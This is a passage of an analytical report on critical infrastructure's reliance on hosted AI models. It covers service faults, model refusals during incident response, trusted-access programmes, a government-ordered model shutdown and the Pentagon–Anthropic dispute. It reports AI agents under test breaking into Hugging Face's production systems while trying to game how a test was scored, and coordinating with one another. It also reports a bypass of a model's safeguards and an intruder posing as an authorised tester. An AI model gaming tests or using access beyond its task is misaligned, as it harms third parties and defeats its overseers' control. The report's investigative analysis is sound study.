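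Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints, because it could not easily distinguish the early reports from the usual variation in feedback. It rolled back the first fault on 2 September, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*. On 12 September Anthropic announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), that it had found the causes and deployed fixes. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, about six weeks after the first complaints. FAUN.dev dates the last fix, for customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, to the following day. A customer who buys a model through a cloud company should therefore check that a fix has reached that platform before relying on the developer's notice.

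Users had little evidence beyond the answers themselves. They could show that a response was poor, but not that the service had changed or why. Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Customers could not check this, and a fault and a deliberate reduction in quality might have looked the same from outside.

The utility's monthly test of 250 old alerts might not have caught such a problem either. A fault in one request in a hundred would affect two or three of the 250. Even if the model got all of those wrong, its accuracy would fall from 95% to about 94%, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. A fault that ruined one answer in ten would lower accuracy to about 86%, which the test would detect if the fault was still active when it ran.

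Odd characters are much easier to catch. The application expects the name of one of three queues, so it can reject anything else immediately and send the alert to a person. This check does not catch a wrong answer in the right format.

Some later changes affected requests on their way to the model. Dragos found one seller that secretly adds about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. Hidden instructions of that length could change how a model sorts alerts, and the customer would see only its own prompt in its logs. The customer might notice the extra tokens on its bill, if the seller charges for them. Novita's routing fault changed which company handled some requests, but it would not necessarily have altered the answers, so tests of answer quality could miss it.

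Companies also make deliberate changes without notice. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 gave weaker answers about advanced AI development because of a policy, not a fault. Customers need a dated record of their own tests in either case, because the provider may describe any decline as normal variation.

### Would an in-house service do better?

None of these studies sent the same bait through models that organisations run themselves, or compared the outages of self-hosted models with those of outside services. The evidence therefore cannot show which leaks or fails more often overall, but it does show which problems self-hosting would remove. A prompt that never leaves the utility cannot reach a marketplace seller or a router's undisclosed partner, and the utility doesn't have to trust anyone else's no-retention setting.

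Other problems would remain. If the utility ran SGLang itself, its three-person team would have to learn of any serious flaw and fix it before an attacker used it. One of its own coding agents could publish an access token, as happened at Together AI. The utility could also set the system up carelessly. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a scan by Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, that found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. Only 2% had a login check at the web level, though some of the others may require a key at a later stage. The scan also does not give the total number of AI systems, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for self-hosted ones.

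The result for outages depends largely on spare equipment. Suppose the utility's only AI server breaks down once every two years and takes three days to repair. That averages 36 hours of downtime a year, slightly less than the 44 hours assumed earlier for a hosted model, but each outage would last three days. A second server would shorten the outage, unless a faulty update stopped both.

According to the Chinese-language digest, Dragos thinks self-hosting is worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work, and that buying directly from the company that runs the model carries the least exposure of the hosted options. The utility might therefore analyse scripts and network diagrams in-house and use a hosted model to sort routine alerts. It could then plant the same kind of canary in both systems and make its own direct comparison.

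## Case report: investigating the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat in a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face moved its most sensitive security analysis onto its own machines because hosted models would not do it. The company released the first public account of the investigation, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after it cut off the agents' access.

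### A log too long to read

Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 for 9 to 13 July, including 7,677 on Saturday 11 July. At one minute per action, one analyst would need about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them all. About 4,900 of the actions took place before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, so the investigators had more evidence than a victim's own logs would ordinarily provide.

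Some of the evidence was misleading. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training institute SANS, described records full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face could not tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee was summarising a post-mortem that he co-wrote and the Hugging Face team reviewed.

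Like the water utility, Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and this sorting revealed the attack. According to noze, however, the alerts did not reach the right people as they should have. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The team first tried to analyse the log with hosted models. This required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The disclosure did not name the models, but Fortune (2026) later reported that they were Anthropic's.

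The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. AI agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or credentials left its systems. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* gives the model's release date as 16 June, which was less than a month before the attack began.

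The claim about hours is Hugging Face's own estimate comparing AI with the usual way of working. It does not show whether GLM-5.2 was faster or slower than a hosted model would have been if one had accepted the work. The disclosure also gives no error rate for the agents' analysis.

Evidence from OpenAI later supported parts of Hugging Face's account. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. This supports the account but does not prove it, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a general precaution. OpenAI's records also show that the agents lost access on 13 July, which matches Hugging Face's account.

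### Who could see what

On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model the attacker had used. It thought the attacker might have bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none.

OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact with Hugging Face to 16 July.

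On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found the Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had also found. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

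Hugging Face therefore had evidence in its own records pointing to OpenAI, but neither company established the connection until they compared their findings. They made the connection using credentials, a server name and an account name, without needing to examine a model's parameters.

| | What it could examine | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The attackers' actions, its own systems and the credentials they touched | The model's identity, the agents' instructions and their recorded reasoning |
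| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts and messages, and its own security alerts | Hugging Face's internal evidence, until the two companies compared findings |
| METR | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, the main model itself and events outside the agreed dates |

OpenAI had the records but did not understand them in time. On 27 June, its staff traced a security alert to agents in an earlier run of the same test and saw no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a second alert, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that its incident-response leaders did not at the time recognise the significance of the agents' communication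 with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

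Hugging Face could not have established this with confidence from its own records. Its staff had worked out that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as one of them told Fortune. The magazine described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which pointed to a somewhat different motive. An organisation can often use its own logs to establish what an outside AI system did, but it may need the provider's records to find out why.

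METR's access had limits too. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. On the first visit, METR worked with about 285 selected transcripts. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, after METR pointed out the gaps. According to METR, any removals important to its conclusions are noted in the report.

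The agreed questions also did not cover how far the intruders got, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would be adequate. Customers of either company might care more about these than about the agents' motives. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

Outsiders still had difficulty establishing the extent of the damage. In July, Lee reported Hugging Face's statement that the attackers had taken no user data. OpenAI's August report describes an agent downloading a private file from a user's Hugging Face account. The two companies may define user data differently, but a user who wanted to know what the agents had taken would have needed statements from both.

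METR met the same kind of obstacle as Hugging Face. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters initially interfered with the work. OpenAI gave METR a version without those filters, which METR calls "crucial for our work". The investigators were on OpenAI's premises, at its invitation, when they needed the exemption, whereas a customer under attack has to reach the right person at the provider and prove who it is.

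METR's experience also shows a risk of using AI to speed up an investigation. Its AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Hugging Face used AI for a similar task and may have had the same problem, though it used a different model and analysed a different kind of record.

All this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. If criminals had carried out the attack with a model on their own computers, no company would have had a second set of records to share. Hugging Face would probably still have known what happened on its systems, but might never have learned which model they had used.

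### Did the refusals slow the response?

Cisco Talos, the security research group that published Bianco's *The safety penalty*, says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. It gives no figure for the delay, and Hugging Face's disclosure mentions none. Cisco is a partner in OpenAI's access programme, so it has a commercial interest in how companies solve this problem.

An analysis that began after 13 July could not have shortened the intrusion, so it matters when the refusals happened. The disclosure does not give the time of the first one. Lee places them "in the middle" of the response, but a response to a breach continues long after the intruder has gone. If the first refusal came after Hugging Face had cut off access, the harm would have been a delay in answering questions such as which credentials to replace and whom to warn. Those questions are still urgent at that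 stage because a stolen password works until someone changes it.

The earlier failure to escalate alerts may have done more harm. The agents were in the production systems from 11 July until 13 July, and they might have been removed sooner if someone had called the right person faster, whichever model was later used to read the log.

Critics also argue that Hugging Face could have applied for looser guardrails before the attack. OpenAI had a suitable programme by May 2026, when CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber was for defensive work, including malware analysis. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the incident, which suggests that Hugging Face could have qualified earlier.

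This criticism is partly fair, because a platform that stores other people's code and data should expect to analyse malicious files one day. But OpenAI's approval would not have changed the guardrails on Anthropic's models, so the team would still have had to switch providers. Approval was not certain either, as Turner (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, described OpenAI's scheme as reserved for a select number of organisations.

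Lee argues that permission from a provider is not enough: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". A provider can narrow an exemption or suffer an outage, but an organisation that has already tested a second model on real attack data can keep working. Hugging Face likewise advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and benefits when more organisations use them, but its advice also follows from what happened.

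Hugging Face says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Looser guardrails would help attackers as well as defenders. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes an intruder who got help from AI agents by posing as an authorised security tester. A provider that accepted every claim to be investigating a breach would make that deception easier.

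### How trusted access programmes work

Because a trusted access programme checks customers in advance, the filter can let through requests from them that it would otherwise block in case they came from an attacker. OpenAI has changed its programme quickly. In May it had three levels: the standard model, the same model with Trusted Access for Cyber, and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work. In June, ITPro reported that security companies could also build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products and services. On 10 August, four weeks after the intrusion ended, OpenAI announced an expansion under the name Daybreak, with two levels of access.

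| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Most company security teams, once approved | "Trusted customer partners" |
| Models | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with adjusted safeguards | Specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, finding and fixing flaws | Penetration testing, checking whether an exploit works, research on new flaws |

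UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* and Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describe Daybreak Blue, which covers the work that Hugging Face needed in July. The description includes incident response, which was not on CyberScoop's list in May, although malware analysis was.

An organisation can also get help through a partner. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists sixteen partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. The partner uses the model for the customer within agreed limits, and the partner's staff review the findings. Depending on the work, OpenAI may require identity checks, logging, monitoring, human oversight and a defined scope for testing.

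Only the partner has access to the model, not the customer. This suits a utility that has nobody qualified to use such a model, but the utility would depend on the partner to respond when called and on OpenAI to keep the partner approved. The utility's data would also be more exposed, because the partner's staff would see it.

OpenAI does not say how long approval takes. Its instructions for prospective partners list four stages, none with a deadline: the company applies, discusses its plans with OpenAI if they seem suitable, builds and tests its service, and launches it. These instructions are for companies that want to sell security services, and a team that wants Blue for its own use may have a shorter wait. But an organisation that first applies during an attack has no promise of an answer within a week.

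OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, so cost may be a smaller obstacle than it was. But the credits do not speed up approval or give customers any say over later changes to the guardrails.

Hugging Face kept the attackers' data and the credentials in it on its own machines, which it calls the second benefit of running GLM-5.2 itself. A Blue customer would send the same material to OpenAI, which may log and monitor the work. Trusted access could therefore have solved the problem of refusals, but it would not have kept the data in-house.

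### OpenCode's breach in October

There is less evidence about a second case, an attack on OpenCode, an open-source AI coding agent. On 17 October 2026, the company announced that attackers had broken into an older system overnight and affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode Console, its online platform. Some of those users had stored API keys, the passwords that give access to AI services, on the platform. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reported that keys for all three companies' models might have leaked.

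InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026) reports OpenCode co-founder Dax Raad as saying that attackers tried continuously for 48 hours to break into the project's systems, and that the team had to keep defensive AI agents running around the clock.

The published summaries only partly support the account that drew attention to this case, in which a company met refusals during an attack and then gained wider access. InternetUA and Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, both draw on a TechCrunch report and conclude that companies without verified access to less restricted models struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks. Neither describes a refused request, names the model or states that OpenCode later gained access. OpenCode evidently had AI agents working on its defence throughout, so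 any refusals did not stop all of its work.

The OpenCode case is therefore weak evidence about guardrails, but it is better evidence about the risk of leaving keys with an outside company, because customers lost money through them. Users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and some of more than $1,000. A customer's own billing alerts can reveal misuse before the supplier's notice arrives. One developer noticed spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before going to bed, and OpenCode emailed affected users in the morning.

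Those customers also had trouble finding out what had happened. OpenCode said the breach was part of a large-scale distillation attack, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. Sceptics replied that nobody had shown what the attackers used the keys for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) reports that OpenCode had not explained how the attackers got in, how it had stored the keys or how much misuse there had been.

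Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed had leaked. This protected customers from further charges, but any application that relied on one of those keys would have stopped working until its owner replaced the key. The water utility should know where its key is stored and who can replace it at night.

### What a hospital or utility can learn from this

Hugging Face specialises in AI models and has staff who could set up a large open-weight model during an incident. Cisco Talos thinks most organisations could not have done the same, which is plausible even for those with good security teams. The cost of keeping such a model ready is a separate obstacle.

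If each entry took a minute, the water utility's three analysts could together read about 1,440 log entries in an eight-hour day. They would need more than twelve days to read a log as long as Hugging Face's, and nobody would be free to watch for new alerts. A smaller organisation may therefore need AI help more than Hugging Face did, but be less able to replace a model that refuses to help.

It may also have less evidence to analyse. Hugging Face ran the systems the agents attacked, so it could collect records from them directly. A hospital that rents its patient-record software from one company and its network monitoring from another would have to ask both for their logs before any model could analyse them.

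Hospitals and utilities would also find it harder to rebuild a third of their infrastructure. Hugging Face could replace suspicious servers with clean copies of the software. A hospital cannot take a third of its scanners and monitors out of use for days without affecting patients, and a utility has to keep water flowing while it checks its pump controllers. They have a greater need to know exactly which machines an intruder touched, so a refused analysis could do them more harm.

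The attackers also had an unusual aim, because they were agents looking for a way to pass a test. Criminals who want a ransom or a state that wants to cut off the water would behave differently, so Hugging Face's experience is a poor guide to how much time a defender would have against someone who intended to cause physical damage.

This case proves that refusals by hosted models can block a genuine investigation by a competent, well-known company, although a single case cannot show how often they refuse such work. That possibility is reason enough for the utility to test its own arrangements, even if the risk turns out to be small.

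The team could add old malware samples and made-up attack logs to its daily check for refusals, using the account it would use in an emergency. If the model refuses them, the team can apply for trusted access and record how many days the provider takes to reply. It should then repeat the test, because approval for malware analysis may not cover every request an investigation needs.

Before signing a contract with a security company, a utility can ask similar questions. It can ask whether the company has approved access to a suitable model, whether the company may use that model on the utility's data, and what it will use if the model refuses. It can also ask whose logs the company will analyse first if every water company in the region needs help at the same time.

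## Case reports: access to AI withdrawn or withheld

Hosted models refused one kind of request from Hugging Face but continued to answer others. To comply with a US government order, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, a month before that attack and three days after the models launched.

### Why a rule about nationality became a shutdown

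On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

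The government learned of the Amazon report and sent Anthropic an order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

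Under US export rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology can count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because a user's location does not establish their nationality. A French engineer may work in Chicago, for example. Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality and had no reliable way to check it in real time.

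Also, many of its users are programs. The water utility's application connects with a single key, and the provider never learns who reads the answers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such a rule can extend to foreign staff who use a model only through an internal tool. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked business customers to certify who their users were. But the order took effect at once, so the only sure way to comply was to stop serving everyone.

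Anthropic disputes that the report justified the order. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government had some reason for caution. The company had given the model the strongest safeguards it had ever used, and three days after launch nobody could be sure how far a bypass might reach. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the order deprived defenders of an ability that attackers could still get elsewhere.

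### What customers lost in June

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. The interruption lasted at least 438 hours, about ten times the 44 hours a year assumed earlier for ordinary outages. The shutdown also covered AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry, so customers who bought the model through a cloud company had no protection. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to restore access there "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. The model returned with a stricter filter, so customers had to test it again before relying on it.

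There is little evidence of actual harm. Anthropic apologised for the disruption and said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it named no customer whose work had stopped. Greenberg Traurig wrote only that companies with Fable 5 built into their systems "may experience service interruption".

The harm was probably small, because few organisations can test a model and give it important work within three days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could return to the model they had used the week before.

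Applications that adopt the newest model automatically were more exposed. If the seller of the water utility's application had moved it to Fable 5 on the Thursday, it would have stopped sorting alerts on Friday evening. Switching back to Opus 4.8 might have taken a few minutes, but perhaps only the seller could have done it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check model names, aliases and fallback rules for hidden links to a suspended model, and to review their validation procedures before they reroute work. For the utility, that would mean testing the substitute on its 250 old alerts.

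A second American provider might not have helped a customer who needed the newest capabilities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A single government can therefore disrupt access to several providers at once.

Customers had no warning, though Anthropic may have had some. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests from the administration to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Customers also had no say in when the service would return. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.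 Anthropic has promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, which may make another sudden order less likely. Bove still describes a lasting risk that the government could turn off the company's models whenever it sees fit.

### Who received the models for defensive work

Most organisations never had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with an earlier Mythos model, and the project's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic also gave access to parts of the US government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the government, cites news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model.

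After the June shutdown, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the government approved its return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over the remaining partners in the US and abroad. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was back, but did not mention the foreign partners separately.

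A European bank or grid operator in the programme would therefore have waited at least four days longer than the favoured American partners, and its own government could not have shortened the wait. Organisations outside the programme had no date for access. Anthropic's notice does not give the names or number of its international partners, so it does not show how many European agencies, banks or infrastructure operators had access.

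Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because it considered the model better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and therefore very attractive to criminals. The US government said it feared that hostile users would remove the safeguards from the public version. Both reasons are plausible, since a tool that finds flaws helps whoever uses it first.

Restricted access can also protect organisations that are left out. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, a water utility's billing computers become safer at the next update. This does little for the utility's pump controllers if their manufacturer has no access to Mythos. The utility could look for flaws itself with a public model, but only as far as that model's filters allow.

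An organisation that is refused a model can be at a serious disadvantage if attackers obtain similar tools first. However, the refusal is not a loss of control over its systems, because it never had the model to depend on.

### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

Earlier in 2026 the US government, as a customer of Anthropic, treated the company's influence over its own AI model as a danger. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security work and supplies through partner companies. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

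On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive defence systems, or he might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

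The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, but civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable the service and only then told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that an organisation with an exit plan would already have done.

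Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page Pentagon memo. He warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his view, Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot read the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before they approve it. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

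This is why Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for the public in June but could not switch off the Pentagon's copy. It also gave the Pentagon more control over its copy than the water utility has over its hosted model.

The remaining worry was about what Anthropic builds into a model before delivery. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had already found in 2025 that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Tests before deployment would probably catch common refusals like these, but no set of tests can cover every situation in a war.

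The government also feared delay. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. A commander with only minutes to act could not rely on such a call, and neither could the utility's duty officer at 2:10 a.m.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and the ban on federal use, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, explained at the time that civilian agencies could continue to work with Anthropic. Defence contractors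 could also use Claude, except for Pentagon work.

In a final ruling on 27 August, Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the day after the Pentagon's formal designation, Michael was still negotiating a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

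In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The remaining disagreement is about whether the state may go beyond ending a contract and label the supplier a threat.

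On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling relies more on restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude than on the idea of a remote switch. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

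*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

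The wording of the two laws may explain part of the split. The law Lin applied defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The 2018 law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person", which can more easily include an American company that means no harm. The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin saw retaliation for criticism, whereas the majority in Washington held that the Pentagon had acted because it considered a contract term essential and Anthropic refused it.

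Anthropic replied that it "respectfully disagrees" and pointed to Lin's ruling. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

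The Pentagon's concern about refusals trained into a model is reasonable, and it applies to every customer whose model's developer decides what the model will not do. The evidence for deliberate sabotage is much weaker. The government's own conduct counts against the sabotage claim, since agencies were adopting Mythos in April, within weeks of the designation.

### The prosecutor's email

A 2025 dispute over access to email, which did not involve AI, raises the same question of who controls a service that an American company provides. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people accused of war crimes. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* recounts a May 2025 Associated Press report that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

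Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the same, according to Techzine. This is consistent with the original report, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one official lost his account.

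Microsoft's later evidence made it less clear who had made the decision. Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft executive, gave evidence at the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) hearing on 10 February 2026. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* quotes him as telling the committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the record and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

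The correction weakens Microsoft's claim that the court made the decision, but does not by itself prove that Microsoft acted alone. The court might have agreed to give up one account because it feared losing all its Microsoft services. In either case, the pressure came from a government that the court does not answer to.

### Lost control or inconvenience?

| Who lost or lacked access | Who decided | Notice | Fallback | Time to recovery |
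|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic cut off everyone | None | Older Claude models and other providers | About 18 days, with no date given for cloud platforms |
| Mythos 5 partners | The same | None | Older and more restricted models | Two weeks for some US organisations, longer for others |
| Organisations never given Mythos | Anthropic and, from June, the US government | Not applicable | Public models with stricter filters | No date |
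| The Pentagon | The Pentagon itself | 180 days, which it set | Other suppliers | Exclusion still in force in November |
| Civilian US agencies | The President | Hours to days at several agencies | Other suppliers | A judge halted the ban in March |
| The ICC's prosecutor | The US government imposed sanctions; who disconnected the account is unclear | Talks between Microsoft and the court from February 2025 | A Swiss email service | Replaced by another service |

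For most Fable 5 customers, the June shutdown was an inconvenience. They could no longer choose to use the model, but they could replace it in time. This was largely luck, because the order came three days after launch and named only two models. Had the order come a year later, many customers might have rebuilt their work around Fable 5, and Anthropic might have retired the models they used before. Those customers would then have had no tested substitute.

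Mythos 5 partners had less choice because, according to Anthropic, nothing else was as good at finding flaws. They too had used this version for only three days, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which suggests that partners could have gone back to the April version. The shutdown may have delayed some repairs, but it is weak evidence that any partner lost control of its own systems.

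The civilian agencies' case is closer to a real loss of access. The federal government as a whole chose to give up the tool, but individual agencies had to do so before they knew what depended on it. The Pentagon kept much more control. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors", and the department gave itself six months to switch. It was able to stop using the model and replace it, and its complaint was that Anthropic wanted a say in what the model may do.

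Khan's case is the clearest loss of access, though it affected only one account. The ICC could not keep Khan, its chief prosecutor, on its email system, an example of the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman describe. A replacement account let him write to people again, but changing provider does not by itself transfer old messages or ensure that every contact has the new address.

A legal duty on providers to help customers leave would have helped little in June, because this help takes time and the order took effect the same evening. Customers needed a substitute they had already tested. For customers outside the United States, it would ideally have been one that the US government could not also restrict.

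## Surveys and sector studies: how far critical infrastructure depends on outside AI

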